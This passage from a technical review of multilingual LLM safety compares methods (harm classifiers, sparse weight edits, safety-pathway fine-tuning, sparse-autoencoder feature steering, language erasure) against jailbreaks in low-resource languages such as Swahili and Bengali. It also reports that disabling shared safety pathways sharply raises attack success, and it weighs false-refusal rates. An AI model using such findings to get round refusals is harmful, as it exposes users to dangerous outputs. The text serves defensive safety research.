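Here $c$ is the highest accuracy the classifier can approach, $a$ determines how far below $c$ it starts, and $b$ determines how quickly it catches up. With invented values of $c = 0.95$, $a = 0.9$ and $b = 5$, a model that scores 25% on the exam, as it would by guessing, would have a harm accuracy of 71%. Harm accuracy would rise to 86% at an exam score of 45%, and to 92% at 65%. The first 20 points gained on the exam would raise harm accuracy by 15 points, and the next 20 by only about 6.

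The curve fit very well, with an $R^2$ of 0.988, where 1 would be perfect. However, it has three adjustable constants and the paper lists only six sizes of Qwen2.5, which makes a close fit easier to get. The comparison also doesn't isolate competence in Swahili, since larger models are better at most things.

Verma and colleagues have better evidence on this point because they compared languages within a single model. Across 53 natural languages and 20 ciphers (encodings such as shifting each letter along the alphabet), their classifier tended to recognise harm better in those where Llama was better at telling positive from negative film reviews. The classifier averaged 86% accuracy on natural languages and 73% on ciphers.

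But harm accuracy was sometimes fairly high in languages where the model's accuracy in judging reviews was close to chance. The classifier may have responded to a few alarming words rather than the meaning of the sentence. It may also have flagged text it couldn't interpret, which would raise its score on many of the tests. It detected 93.8% of MultiJail prompts, but all of those are harmful, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 100%. On the four toxicity tests, where flagging everything would not work, it scored between 69% and 77%.

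If the link with competence is real, this approach should fail in languages the model barely understands. LASA accepts this and claims transfer only where the model understands the language well enough. Its two main models averaged 43% and 44% on the exam in Swahili, Bengali and Javanese. It didn't test languages such as Twi or Yoruba, where the harm signal may be much weaker.

Even Qwen's Swahili results are hard to reconcile with those of Oppong and colleagues. At layer 16 of the same model, three layers before the bottleneck, the difference between harmful and safe Swahili prompts retained about −1% of the English signal. If harm in Swahili were undetectable there, a classifier trained on other languages could hardly have cut attack success from 56% to 13%, unless it flagged Swahili prompts more or less indiscriminately. More likely, the mismatched safe prompts in Oppong and colleagues'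 study made their figure too low. A nonlinear classifier trained in three languages may also detect harm that a single English direction misses. But only a test on harmless Swahili prompts could rule out indiscriminate flagging.

### What the tests leave out

Neither the main paper nor its appendices report a false refusal rate in any language. The capability scores show only that the models don't refuse everything. The paper's column headings for the maths and conversation tests appear to be swapped, and the table below corrects this.

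| Test | Llama, before and after | Qwen, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, English | 65.0% and 65.0% | 67.5% and 70.0% |
| MMLU, other languages | 48.5% and 50.0% | 48.8% and 58.3% |
| Maths (MGSM), English | 87.2% and 88.8% | 91.6% and 91.2% |
| Maths (MGSM), other languages | 66.3% and 67.3% | 61.1% and 59.4% |
| Conversation (MT-Bench, out of 10), English | 7.41 and 7.54 | 7.89 and 7.80 |
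| Conversation (MT-Bench, out of 10), other languages | 5.69 and 5.94 | 6.41 and 6.21 |

Llama improved slightly or stayed the same on every test. Qwen gained 9.5 points on the exam in other languages but lost a little on the other tests. Yang and colleagues don't explain the large gain, and safety training is an unlikely cause. Qwen may have learned to answer in the expected format from the general conversation data, but we can't tell without scores for the ordinary training methods, which used similar data.

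Harmless requests that sound dangerous, like those in XSTest, are harder to classify. Balani and Panda's Qwen probe reached an AUC of 0.991 on ordinary prompts in Swahili, but 0.786 on XSTest. If harm scores follow bell curves of equal width and a developer sets the cutoff to catch 87% of harmful prompts, the probe would flag about 1% of harmless ordinary prompts and half of the harmless prompts in XSTest.

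LASA's classifier could be much better than this, since it was trained on three languages and uses a different layer, but it could also be worse. Nobody has published the measurement. A fair comparison would test each method on the same harmless but alarming prompts in Swahili and Bengali and report false refusals alongside attack success. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that some of LASA's advantage in Swahili comes from refusing more of everything that sounds risky.

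The classifier's two labels add to this uncertainty. Yang and colleagues used only clearly harmful or clearly harmless prompts, leaving out those where the danger depends on how the model answers. For example, a model can usefully explain how a poison works without helping anyone commit a crime. A single warning to refuse leaves little room for such an answer, though the team notes that the same design could use a classifier with several labels or a continuous risk score.

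LASA also handles indirect requests less well. In tests on harmful requests rewritten with emoji, it reduced attack success from 29% to 3% when the emoji closely matched the original words, but from 33% to 11% when they only hinted at the meaning. ORPO, which doesn't use a classifier, reached 4% on the second kind. A middle layer may not yet contain a meaning that the model has to work out in several steps, so a classifier there can miss it. It could also miss euphemisms and local slang in any language, and translated benchmarks contain few of those.

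## Editing weights so that harmful requests resemble English ones

LASA relies on a classifier to detect harmful requests. A more direct approach changes the model's weights so that a harmful request in Bengali triggers the same internal response as its English translation, while harmless Bengali requests are processed as before. This is selective invariance, meaning that the internal response is independent of language only for harmful requests.

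Unlike linear erasure, this edit leaves most language identity in place, so the model can still tell which language to reply in. It also avoids the errors that full invariance forces when harm is more common in one language. But fitting the edit requires knowing which prompts are harmful in each language.

### An edit with an exact solution

In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) compute such an edit in one pass, without training. They first look for "safety neurons", the MLP neurons that are more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. A neuron qualifies if the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts is more than two standard deviations above the typical difference in its layer, or if that difference is larger than the neuron's own standard deviation within each group.

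Let $W$ hold the input weights of these neurons, and let each row of $X$ be the hidden state of a harmful prompt in a language other than English. The neurons currently receive $XW$. The target $Y$ is the pattern they show for harmful requests in English, so the gap to close is $G = Y - XW$. The edit $\Delta$ is the change in weights that minimizes

$$\lVert X\Delta - G\rVert^2 \;+\; \gamma\,\lVert X_{\text{safe}}\,\Delta\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$$

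The first term closes the gap. The second penalises any change in how the neurons respond to harmless prompts, $X_{\text{safe}}$, and the third keeps the edit small. This is a form of linear regression, so it has an exact solution:

$$M = Q^{-1}X^\top G, \qquad Q = X^\top X + \gamma X_{\text{safe}}^\top X_{\text{safe}} + \lambda I$$

Liang and colleagues also limit the edit to $r$ independent directions (its rank). To find the best edit of that rank, they factor $Q$ as $R^\top R$, take the singular value decomposition of $RM$, keep only the $r$ largest singular values, and multiply the resulting matrix on the left by $R^{-1}$.

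The four invented prompts from the section on linear projection show how this works. Suppose one neuron has input weights (1, 0), and the model refuses when the neuron's input exceeds 2. If the size penalty is negligible, the best edit adds (1, 2/3) to the weights.

| Prompt | Hidden state | Neuron's input before | Neuron's input after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, harmless | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| English, harmful | (4, 0) | 4 | 8 |
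| Swahili, harmless | (−2, 3) | −2 | −2 |
| Swahili, harmful | (1, 3) | 1 | 4 |

The harmful Swahili prompt now gives the neuron the same input that harmful English gave it before the edit, and the inputs from harmless prompts are unchanged. The hidden states entering the layer are also unchanged, so a probe there can still identify the language. The neuron's input for harmful English has changed too, because the formula does not keep it fixed.

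The edit depends on harmful and harmless prompts having different hidden states. If a harmless Swahili prompt were also at (1, 3), the edit would raise both inputs by $3/(1+\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 1$, both would go from 1 to 2.5, and the model would refuse both. Balani and Panda found a drop in AUC on alarming but harmless prompts, which suggests that such near-overlaps may be common in low-resource languages.

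Liang and colleagues call their protection for harmless prompts a null-space constraint, but it is only a penalty, so the edit can still change how the model processes harmless prompts if that helps enough with harmful ones. *AlphaSteer* (2025) applies a stricter version to hidden states. It learns a matrix that maps harmful states towards a refusal direction, and allows only matrices that map harmless training states to almost zero.

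### Safer, but least so in Bengali

Liang and colleagues tested seven small models in eight languages: English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Japanese, Thai, Indonesian, Bengali and Hebrew. They fitted the edit on translated questions from other datasets, then tested it on 313 harmful requests per language from the standard StrongREJECT benchmark. They used a safety classifier, Qwen3Guard, to label the replies. The table gives attack success rates and compares the edit with MPO, the multilingual preference training described earlier.

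| Model | Unmodified, average | Edited | MPO | MPO and edit | Bengali, unmodified | Bengali, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.3% | 17.5% | 19.5% | 13.0% | 57.2% | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.7% | 6.5% | 9.3% | 5.4% | 35.1% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 60.9% | 47.7% | 30.4% | 19.0% | 66.5% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 21.4% | 9.8% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 59.7% | 47.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 24.6% | 13.0% | 4.0% | 3.9% | 58.1% | 48.6% |
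| Qwen2.5 3B | 25.7% | 8.9% | 7.5% | 2.4% | 50.2% | 35.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.3% | 5.0% | 3.4% | 1.2% | 31.3% | 19.2% |

The edit takes a single calculation and made every model safer on average. MPO did better than the edit on all five Qwen models but worse on the two Llama models. Using both methods together gave the safest average result for every model.

Bengali was the most vulnerable language in six of the seven models, and the edit cut attack success there by only 16% to 41%. In Hebrew, attacks on both Llama models succeeded slightly more often after the edit. The method therefore helped less where models were most vulnerable, although the paper describes the gains as especially large in low-resource languages.

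The edit seems to have strengthened refusal in general, besides making other languages resemble English. In Qwen2.5 3B, attack success fell from 19.5% to 4.5% in English and from 20.4% to 1.3% in Chinese. An edit that only copied the model's English behaviour couldn't have lowered the English rate, or brought the Chinese rate far below where English started. In the worked example, too, the neuron's input for harmful English doubled.

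The edit mostly preserved general ability. Scores on MGSM (maths) and M-MMLU (general knowledge) fell by at most 2.5 points, and usually by less than one. These tests can't show much about the smallest models, since Llama 3.2 1B scored 26.5% on M-MMLU, barely above guessing. The evaluation didn't measure false refusals or check which language the models replied in. Reply language could be a problem because *When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026) found that features linked to harm overlap with language identity in some models.

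In further tests on Llama 3.2 1B, removing the harmless prompts left attack success unchanged but lowered the maths score from 18.4% to 11.0%, so the penalty based on those prompts does protect ability. Removing what appears to be the size penalty lowered the maths score to 0.1% and raised attack success to 68.6%. An edit with four directions worked as well as one with 512, so the rank hardly mattered. The method of picking neurons also made little difference, as another method gave 14.9% attack success instead of 17.5%. Liang and colleagues don't report a test with randomly chosen neurons, so it is unclear how much the edit depends on finding safety neurons.

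### Pathways shared with English

Miao and colleagues train the model instead of calculating an edit, but they change only the neurons that English refusals depend on. They used English and nine other languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Nepali, and included random controls.

For each language, they ran the model on 802 jailbreak prompts paired with refusals and 1,000 ordinary prompts paired with ordinary answers. They scored each neuron by how much its activation contributed to the answer, took the top 3% in each layer for the refusals, and dropped any that were also in the top 3% for the ordinary answers.

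They then looked for links between the remaining neurons in neighbouring layers. Two neurons are linked if they tend to be active on the same prompts, more so for harmful prompts than harmless ones. They are also linked if setting the earlier neuron to its average for harmless prompts changes the later one more than doing the same to random neurons does. The linked neurons form that language's safety pathways, and the links it shares with English are the shared pathways.

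Disabling the shared pathways in Qwen3 8B, by setting their neurons to their average values on harmless requests, raised attack success from 32.5% to 91.7% on AdvBench-x, a translated set of harmful requests. Disabling the same number of random pathways left it at 32.3%. The links between neurons may matter too, because disabling equally important neurons outside the pathways did much less damage.

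Miao and colleagues translated harmful requests and their refusals into the other languages, then fine-tuned the model on all of them, updating only the weights on the English safety pathways. The table gives average attack success on MultiJail in 12 languages. LoRA is a common method that trains a small set of added weights.

| Model | Unmodified | All weights trained | LoRA | Random pathways | English safety pathways | Share of weights on those pathways |
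|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.9% | 8.7% | 2.5% | 9.6% | 2.5% | 0.46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.9% | 8.9% | 5.9% | 9.0% | 5.0% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3 8B | 28.1% | 24.5% | 24.9% | 26.9% | 8.3% | 0.59% |

Choosing the right neurons made a large difference for Qwen3. For Llama, random pathways produced most of the improvement, so the multilingual data probably mattered more than where the team applied it. For Gemma, LoRA worked equally well.

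The scores are least certain in the languages of most interest. GPT-4o judged the replies, and it agreed with a second judge, Llama Guard 3, on 97% of English replies but only 65% to 67% of replies in Swahili, Nepali and Bengali.

Unlike most of the work discussed so far, this study measured false refusals, using XSTest's harmless requests that sound dangerous. The rate fell from 0.8% to 0.4% for Gemma and from 6.4% to 4.0% for Llama, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% for Qwen3, the model the method had seemed to help most. XSTest was written in English, and the paper doesn't mention translating it. The only multilingual check used exam questions, which the models almost never refused, so false refusals could be much more common in Swahili or Bengali.

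### Training only in English

Miao and colleagues also trained the same pathways on English data alone. An earlier study, *Who Transfers Safety?* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), also used only English data but trained individual safety neurons in the attention layers instead of pathways in the MLPs. The table compares average attack success on MultiJail.

| Study and model | Unmodified | English data only | English and other languages |
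|---|---|---|---|
| Miao, Gemma 2 9B | 12.3% | 3.9% | 2.3% |
| Miao, Qwen3 8B | 15.2% or 28.1% | 23.4% | 8.3% |
| Zhang, Gemma 2 9B | 10.9% | 23.5% | 1.6% |
| Zhang, Qwen3 8B | 19.9% | 21.7% | 8.8% |
| Zhang, Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5% | 11.0% | 2.2% |

Training that included other languages worked better than English-only training in every case. Miao and colleagues give two conflicting figures for unmodified Qwen3, so English-only training either made it less safe or helped only a little. In Zhang and colleagues' study, English-only training made Gemma much less safe, raising attack success on AdvBench-x from 7.8% to 42.9%. That result needs confirmation, since English-only training helped Gemma in the later study. The earlier paper also lists identical LoRA scores for Gemma and Llama, which is probably a copying error.

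Miao and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why English data may not be enough. Let $g_{\text{En}}$ and $g_{\text{Sw}}$ be the gradients of the English and Swahili safety losses with respect to the weights on the shared pathways. If training takes a small step of size $\eta$ and gives Swahili examples a weight of $\alpha$, the Swahili loss changes by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{Sw}} \approx -\eta\,\big(g_{\text{Sw}}\cdot g_{\text{En}} + \alpha\,\lVert g_{\text{Sw}}\rVert^2\big)$$

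With English data alone, $\alpha$ is zero, and the effect on the Swahili loss depends on whether the two gradients agree. Suppose both have length 1 and the cosine between them is 0.2. An English-only step lowers the Swahili loss by $0.2\eta$, while adding Swahili examples at equal weight lowers it by $1.2\eta$. If the cosine is −0.2, English training raises the Swahili loss by $0.2\eta$, but training on both still lowers it by $0.8\eta$. Sharing neurons with English is therefore not enough for English training to lower the Swahili loss, because the two gradients must also point in similar directions.

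For the erasure proposal to work, erasing language identity would have to make the English and Swahili gradients agree more, so that training on an English example has some of the effect of training on a Swahili one. Nobody has measured whether it does. Miao and colleagues compared how strongly each shared neuron separates harmful from harmless prompts in English and in each other language, but didn't measure the gradients directly. They found positive agreement for every language, though generally less for those with little training data.

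English-only training has worked better elsewhere. In *One Anchor for All*, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) used it on models that accept both images and text, training only about 0.03% of the weights. For requests where the harm was mainly in the text, it lowered Qwen3-VL 8B's average attack success rate in ten languages from 19.6% to 6.9%. The rate also fell in four languages they hadn't used at all: Arabic, Finnish, Norwegian and Russian. Training random neurons instead lowered the ten-language average to 12.4%.

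Those ten languages all have fairly plentiful data, and the evidence for low-resource languages is limited. Shi and colleagues highlight an attack success rate of zero in Bengali, but the rate was only 0.3% before training, or one prompt in 315. In Javanese, the rate fell from 5.7% to 4.8%, a difference of three prompts.

Training once in English may therefore be enough for languages that a model already handles well. This is much less likely for languages like Bengali, where even a modest amount of translated safety data seems to help a lot. Krasnodębska and colleagues also found that safety transferred better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech, so training in a few well-chosen languages might cover many others. The studies by Miao, Zhang and Shi share two authors, so their agreement on which neurons to train is not fully independent evidence.

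### Data needs and new languages

| Method | Data in languages other than English | Test languages absent from fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse weight editing | Harmful and harmless prompts, no answers | None |
| Shared pathways | Harmful prompts with refusals | Five, left out one at a time |
| English-only training of shared neurons (Shi and colleagues) | Harmful and harmless prompts, only to choose the neurons | Six |

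Sparse weight editing needs the least data per language but has the weakest evidence of transfer. Liang and colleagues call their test "zero-shot", but only the requests were new. They had translated the fitting data into the eight test languages with the same translation system they used for the test, so the results don't show what the edit would do in other languages, such as Swahili or Yoruba.

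Miao and colleagues retrained Gemma five times, each time leaving out one language and then testing on it. Average attack success on MultiJail fell from 10.1% to 3.9% in the left-out languages. The rate fell from 13.7% to 2.9% in Nepali, but only from 13.0% to 7.3% in Bengali. In a similar test by Zhang and colleagues, attack success against Llama in Bengali fell from at least 65% to about 15% or less without any Bengali safety data, although the training data still included Nepali, a related language.

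Self-distillation by Qin and colleagues has both advantages, since it needs no written answers and six of the ten test languages were absent from training. The difference between these requirements matters little for a language with a good translation system, because a developer can translate a few hundred prompts and refusals cheaply. It matters more for languages that machines translate badly, which are often the ones where refusals fail.

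## What changing safety features does to the reply language

Liang and colleagues edited models' weights for safety but didn't check which language the models then replied in. Upadhyaya and Sikdar checked this after changing small sets of internal features linked to harmful or harmless replies in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Some of their edits made the model reply in a language other than the user's. In the worst case, Qwen answered Vietnamese questions in Chinese. Erasing language identity might likewise disturb safety, though Upadhyaya and Sikdar didn't test that.

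### Harm, harmless and language features

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that approximates a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a very long list:

$$h \approx b + \sum_f a_f\, d_f$$

Each direction $d_f$ is a feature, and on any given token almost all the activations $a_f$ are zero. Training pushes the SAE to reproduce the hidden state accurately with few active features, in the hope that each feature will match a recognisable concept. Upadhyaya and Sikdar used a separate SAE for every layer. Their SAEs for Qwen have about 115,000 features each, of which around 65 are active at once.

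To find the relevant features, they took ethically doubtful questions about technology and translated them from English into Chinese, German, Arabic, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Russian and Hindi. Three other language models voted on whether each reply was harmful. For every feature, the team then computed the mutual information between this label $y$ and the feature's activation at the last token of the prompt. Mutual information is zero if the activation is no help in predicting the label, and higher the more it helps. A sign shows which kind of reply the feature goes with:

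$$\text{score}_f = \mathrm{MI}(a_f,y)\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\bar a_f^{\text{harmful}}-\bar a_f^{\text{harmless}}\big)$$

The five features with the highest scores are the harm features for that language and layer, and the five with the most negative scores are the harmless features. The same calculation, with "is this prompt in Hindi?" as the label, gives five Hindi language features.

The harm labels describe the model's reply, not the prompt, so a harm feature is more active when the model is about to give a harmful answer, and suppressing it should make the model safer. By contrast, the harmfulness direction used in studies of refusal separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

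To compare two sets of features $A$ and $B$, the team found the closest match in $B$ for each feature in $A$ and averaged the cosines:

$$\text{overlap}(A,B)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i\in A}\;\max_{j\in B}\;\cos(d_i,d_j)$$

A feature in both sets contributes a cosine of 1. Two sets of five random directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional space would overlap by about 0.02, and sharing one feature would raise that to about 0.2.

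### Late safety signals and an isolated English

In Qwen and Gemma, the harm and harmless features were most informative in the last third of the layers for all eight languages. Llama showed the same pattern except in English, German and Vietnamese, where one of the two features peaked in the middle third. Late peaks are unsurprising when the labels describe replies, because the late layers prepare the reply. A model may still recognise a harmful prompt earlier.

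Models also seem to determine the reply language in their late layers. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, studied sentences that a model translated well for one pair of languages and badly for another. They copied the hidden state of the last prompt token from the successful run into the failing one, one layer at a time. In three models, the copied state began to carry the sentence's content around the middle of the network, but a specific target language other than English only 71% to 88% of the way through. In Llama 3.1 8B, the target language appeared at layer 24 of 32. Upadhyaya and Sikdar found 16 safety peaks in the chat version of this model, 13 of them between layers 23 and 31. The language estimate is rough because it comes from pairs of closely related languages, where copying the state seldom changed the output language.

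Safety features were most informative in different layers from the ones where languages shared them most. In Llama and Gemma, the overlap between languages was highest in the middle third of the layers. The exception was Qwen, where it was highest in the late layers and reached 0.752 between Indonesian and Vietnamese harmless features.

English shared the least with other languages, with a late-layer overlap of at most 0.091 in Llama, 0.101 in Gemma and 0.248 in Qwen. Upadhyaya and Sikdar do not explain this isolation. It may come partly from the SAEs, since those for Llama and Qwen were trained on largely English text. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) compared SAEs trained only on English with otherwise identical ones trained on many languages, and found that the multilingual ones gave better control over Gemma's output language, with smaller gains for Llama. It argues that SAEs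 trained only on English represent other languages weakly. If an SAE has many specialised features for English and a few generic ones for all other languages, English will look isolated even in a model that handles harm similarly in every language.

Safety can transfer even when overlap is low. Ivanova found that adding an English refusal direction more than halved the number of harmful answers in Bashkir and Tajik.

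### Overlap between harm and language

Within each language, the late harm features overlapped strongly with the language features in Llama and Qwen, with averages of 0.296 and 0.345. Hindi in Qwen had the highest overlap, 0.570. In Gemma, the overlap was only 0.077 to 0.129 in six of the eight languages.

Upadhyaya and Sikdar attribute this contrast to the models, but the SAEs differed too. They trained their own for Llama and Qwen but used Google's for Gemma. Google's SAEs had a different design and fewer features, and were trained on the version of Gemma without chat training. Testing two kinds of SAE on the same model would show how much of the contrast comes from Gemma itself.

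Low overlap between sets of five features also doesn't prove that safety and language are separate. Qian and Scherrer tried to switch a smaller Gemma model's output to English by changing three to seven hand-checked features per layer. Only 0% to 5% of outputs were in English, compared with 76% to 97% when they copied the whole hidden state. Much of the signal that selects English was evidently outside the features they picked.

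Another difficulty is that SAEs don't reliably learn the same features each time they are trained. Paulo and Belrose (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025) changed only the random starting weights and found that just 30% of the features in a large SAE reappeared. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) found that the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and that together they tend to span the same subspace each time. An overlap measure based on such subspaces might therefore be more dependable than one based on five individual features.

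The overlap in Llama and Qwen may also have arisen simply because harmful replies and refusals tended to be in different languages. Suppose a model answers some harmful Hindi questions in Hindi and refuses others in English, as the 8B model in RefusEU often did with Slovak. A feature that is active when the model is about to write Hindi would then predict harmful replies and be selected as a harm feature. Suppressing it would reduce both harmful answers and Hindi. This can't explain all of the overlap, because in Qwen the harmless features also overlapped with language for five of the languages. Selecting the features again using only replies in the prompt's language would remove the problem.

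### Suppressing harm features

The team then changed features while the models wrote the first 100 tokens of each reply. Suppressing five Hindi harm features lowered the share of harmful replies from 27.2% to 8.2% in Llama, from 50.9% to 19.6% in Qwen and from 10.9% to 7.5% in Gemma. These features' overlap with the Hindi language features was 0.518 in Llama, 0.541 in Qwen and 0.041 in Gemma. After the edit, Llama and Qwen wrote much less Hindi, while Gemma mostly continued to write in Hindi. Judges rated 95.4% of Gemma's edited replies as highly fluent, but only 76.1% of Llama's and 79.3% of Qwen's. The harm judges were instructed to count incoherent replies as safe, so some of the improvement in Llama and Qwen may come from incoherent replies.

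A second test compared languages within one model by suppressing Llama's harm features on MultiJail, without choosing new features for that dataset. Language loss is the drop in the share of output lines written in the expected language.

| Language | Overlap of harm and language features | Harmful replies, before and after | Language loss | Highly fluent replies after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.182 | 12.2% and 5.1% | 0.039 | 92.6% |
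| Arabic | 0.325 | 20.9% and 13.6% | 0.105 | 88.2% |
| Chinese | 0.414 | 28.5% and 21.7% | 0.225 | 80.4% |
| Vietnamese | 0.470 | 26.5% and 19.6% | 0.195 | 80.0% |

Harmful replies fell by about seven percentage points in every language, but the language loss was five to six times as large in Chinese as in English. The loss mostly rose with overlap, although Chinese lost more than Vietnamese. This is the study's cleanest evidence that overlap matters, because the model, the type of edit and the questions stayed the same. But it covers only four languages, and the loss might be smallest in English because models tend to fall back on English.

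Overlap could cause such losses because, if two features have a cosine of $c$, moving the hidden state by $\alpha$ along one also moves it by $\alpha c$ along the other. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) found that refusal-related features with many close neighbours usually needed a smaller push to increase refusals, presumably because the push also moved the neighbours. The pattern weakened in the deepest layers tested. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) measured unwanted effects directly and could partly predict them from the features' directions and their behaviour on ordinary text. The best predictor differed between models, which is a reason to doubt Upadhyaya and Sikdar's proposal to use one overlap score as a general safety check.

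Each edit also replaced the hidden state with the SAE's approximate copy, a side effect unrelated to overlap. In Llama, the copy captured about 78% of the variation between hidden states. If the copy is worse for Hindi than for English, it could damage Hindi even with no feature changed, but the study doesn't report a control that tests copying alone. Copying evidently doesn't always do harm, though. When the team strengthened harmless features in Llama at a layer where they barely overlapped with German, harmful German replies fell from 28.3% to 16.2% and the language loss was only 0.057.

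### From Vietnamese to Chinese

In one experiment, the team suppressed some of each model's Vietnamese safety features and put Chinese ones in their place, while keeping the questions in Vietnamese. The overlap in the table is now between the two languages' safety features, rather than between safety and language features as before. The published scores imply how many of the five features the two languages shared.

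| Model | Overlap of Vietnamese and Chinese safety features | Shared features | Harmful replies, before and after | Fall in share of lines in Vietnamese | Highly fluent replies after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.028 | 0 | 26.5% and 20.1% | 0.004 | 98% |
| Gemma | 0.223 | 1 | 9.7% and 7.9% | 0.051 | 90% |
| Qwen | 0.809 | 3 | 19.6% and 15.6% | 0.613 | 64% |

Language loss rises with the overlap, but three models are too few to establish a relationship, and Gemma's score comes almost entirely from one shared feature. In Qwen, the safety features on both sides of the swap also overlapped with the language features, at 0.451 for Vietnamese and 0.466 for Chinese. This probably explains the switch in reply language more directly.

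The paper describes Qwen's output as shifting completely to another language. The share of lines in Vietnamese fell by 0.613, which would be a complete shift only if it had started at 61.3%, and the paper doesn't give the starting share. In a published example, the unedited model explains in Vietnamese how to disguise a package, and the edited one refuses in Chinese. A user who reads only Vietnamese couldn't read this safe reply, much like the users whose maths answers became more accurate but were in the wrong language.

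Upadhyaya and Sikdar repeated the Qwen experiment with safety features that were nearly orthogonal to the language features, with overlaps of 0.029 and 0.038. The share of lines in Vietnamese changed by only about 0.01. Harmful replies fell from 19.6% to 17.2%, which is a relative reduction of 12.4%, compared with 20.4% for the original edit. They describe this as a trade-off between safety and keeping the reply language.

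The improvement in reply language is far too large to be chance, but the loss of safety is less certain. If both versions were tested on all 1,500 questions set aside for these experiments, they differ by about 24 harmful replies, which chance could explain. More than a third of replies from the original edit were also less than highly fluent, so some of its extra safety may come from incoherent replies. A trade-off would be likely even if safety didn't depend on language, because the orthogonal features weren't the five that best predicted harmful replies.

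### What overlap would mean for erasure

Erasing language would do the reverse of these experiments, deleting language directions with possible side effects on safety features. An ordinary projection that deletes a direction with cosine $c$ to a safety feature leaves $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ of that feature's length. The feature would keep 99.5% of its length at a cosine of 0.1, roughly Gemma's level, 94% at Qwen's late-layer average of 0.345, and 82% at Qwen's Hindi maximum of 0.570. Deleting five perpendicular language directions, each at a cosine of 0.345 to the safety feature, would leave only 64%. Judging only from this geometry, erasure could noticeably weaken safety features in Qwen's late layers but might hardly affect them in Gemma.

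Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Weakening harm features should make harmful replies rarer, while weakening harmless features could make them more common, and the paper is inconsistent about which set depends more on language. Its results section emphasises that harm features become more tied to language in the late layers of Llama and Qwen. In Llama, only English has harmless features that overlap more with language than its harm features do at every depth. Yet the discussion concludes that harmless features depend more on language in both models, which would make refusals the harder part to transfer. Much of the analysis compares each type of feature with its own average across layers, which can't show which type overlaps more.

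Information about language and harm can be separable even when their directions overlap. If two concepts are statistically dependent, fully erasing one also removes some information about the other, but in the simulations in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, slight dependence caused only slight losses. Using translations of the same prompts removes the dependence between language and harmful prompts, but harmful replies still depend on language as long as the model answers harmful questions more often in Hindi than in English. Harm and harmless features chosen from replies may therefore look more tied to language than the model's recognition of harmful prompts is.

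The harm signal can also be protected during erasure. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, developed SPLICE, a variant of LEACE that prevents linear probes from predicting an attribute while leaving the covariance between the hidden states and a chosen label unchanged. For refusals, the attribute would be language and the label would be whether the prompt is harmful. The method needs harm labels, and it works only if the directions associated with language and harm don't coincide after whitening.

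SPLICE would help most if the rest of the model stayed frozen. Holstege and colleagues prove that a new linear classifier trained on the erased states, without a penalty on large weights, makes the same predictions after SPLICE as after LEACE. The new classifier can compensate for a harm signal that LEACE has shrunk, but with either method it can't recover information that lay only in the deleted directions. Safety fine-tuning changes many nonlinear layers, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. It still suggests that partial overlap would do less damage if developers erased language before safety training than if they erased it from a finished model.

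## Harms and false refusals that depend on the language

The strongest objection to erasing language identity is that a request and its literal translation sometimes deserve different decisions, while most of the remedies so far assume they deserve the same one. The language of a prompt is evidence about where the user lives, and local law, politics, slurs and idioms can affect whether a reply is harmful. When the right decisions differ, a model that treats literal translations identically will be wrong in at least one of the languages.

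### What a prompt's language reveals

*Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) gives the harmless example of a user asking for the emergency number. For an ambulance, the number is 119 in South Korea, 112 in Spain and 911 in Mexico. If the question is in Korean, 119 is almost certainly right, but a model that couldn't detect the language would have to guess. If the question is in Spanish, the language narrows the choice but still leaves more than one possible number. If the user adds "I'm in Mexico City", the answer is 911 in any language.

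That last case suggests a reply to the objection. A model can ignore language identity and still use what the words mean and any location the user gives. Let $m$ be the meaning of a prompt, including any stated place, and $\ell$ its language. Ignoring the language costs nothing in a refusal decision if

$$P(\text{harmful}\mid m,\ell)=P(\text{harmful}\mid m)$$

A request for help with fraud involving *jeonse*, a Korean lump-sum housing deposit, meets this condition because the crime is the same in any language. A slur may also meet it, provided the hidden state captures the word's local meaning and not just its dictionary translation. The condition fails when the right decision depends on the place and the language is the only indication of that place.

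Methods that match translations could also damage meaning. According to *Locally Measuring Cross-lingual Lexical Alignment* (2024), the words closest to "pig" include foods in English and German but only animals in Arabic. Forcing the word for "pig" to have the same representation in all three languages would discard this difference in associations.

Han and colleagues (not the team that studied image captions) measured this kind of loss in Gemma 3 12B. They used two multiple-choice tests in six languages, one on general knowledge and one on everyday life in particular countries. They removed the countries' names from the second test, so the model had to infer the country from the language. They tried four ways of bringing languages closer together, including fine-tuning on translated instructions and adding a vector that moves hidden states towards English. All four raised average general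 knowledge scores by 0.3 to 2.3 points and lowered scores on the local questions by up to 3.4 points.

After fine-tuning, the models also chose answers associated with the United States or Britain more often. The loss of local knowledge may therefore come from moving towards English. An eraser that gives all languages the same average might cause less of this shift. Han and colleagues recovered some of the local knowledge with a second vector, which worked best at layer 28 of 48, while the English vector worked best at layer 20. This is mildly encouraging for designs that erase language in the middle layers and restore it later.

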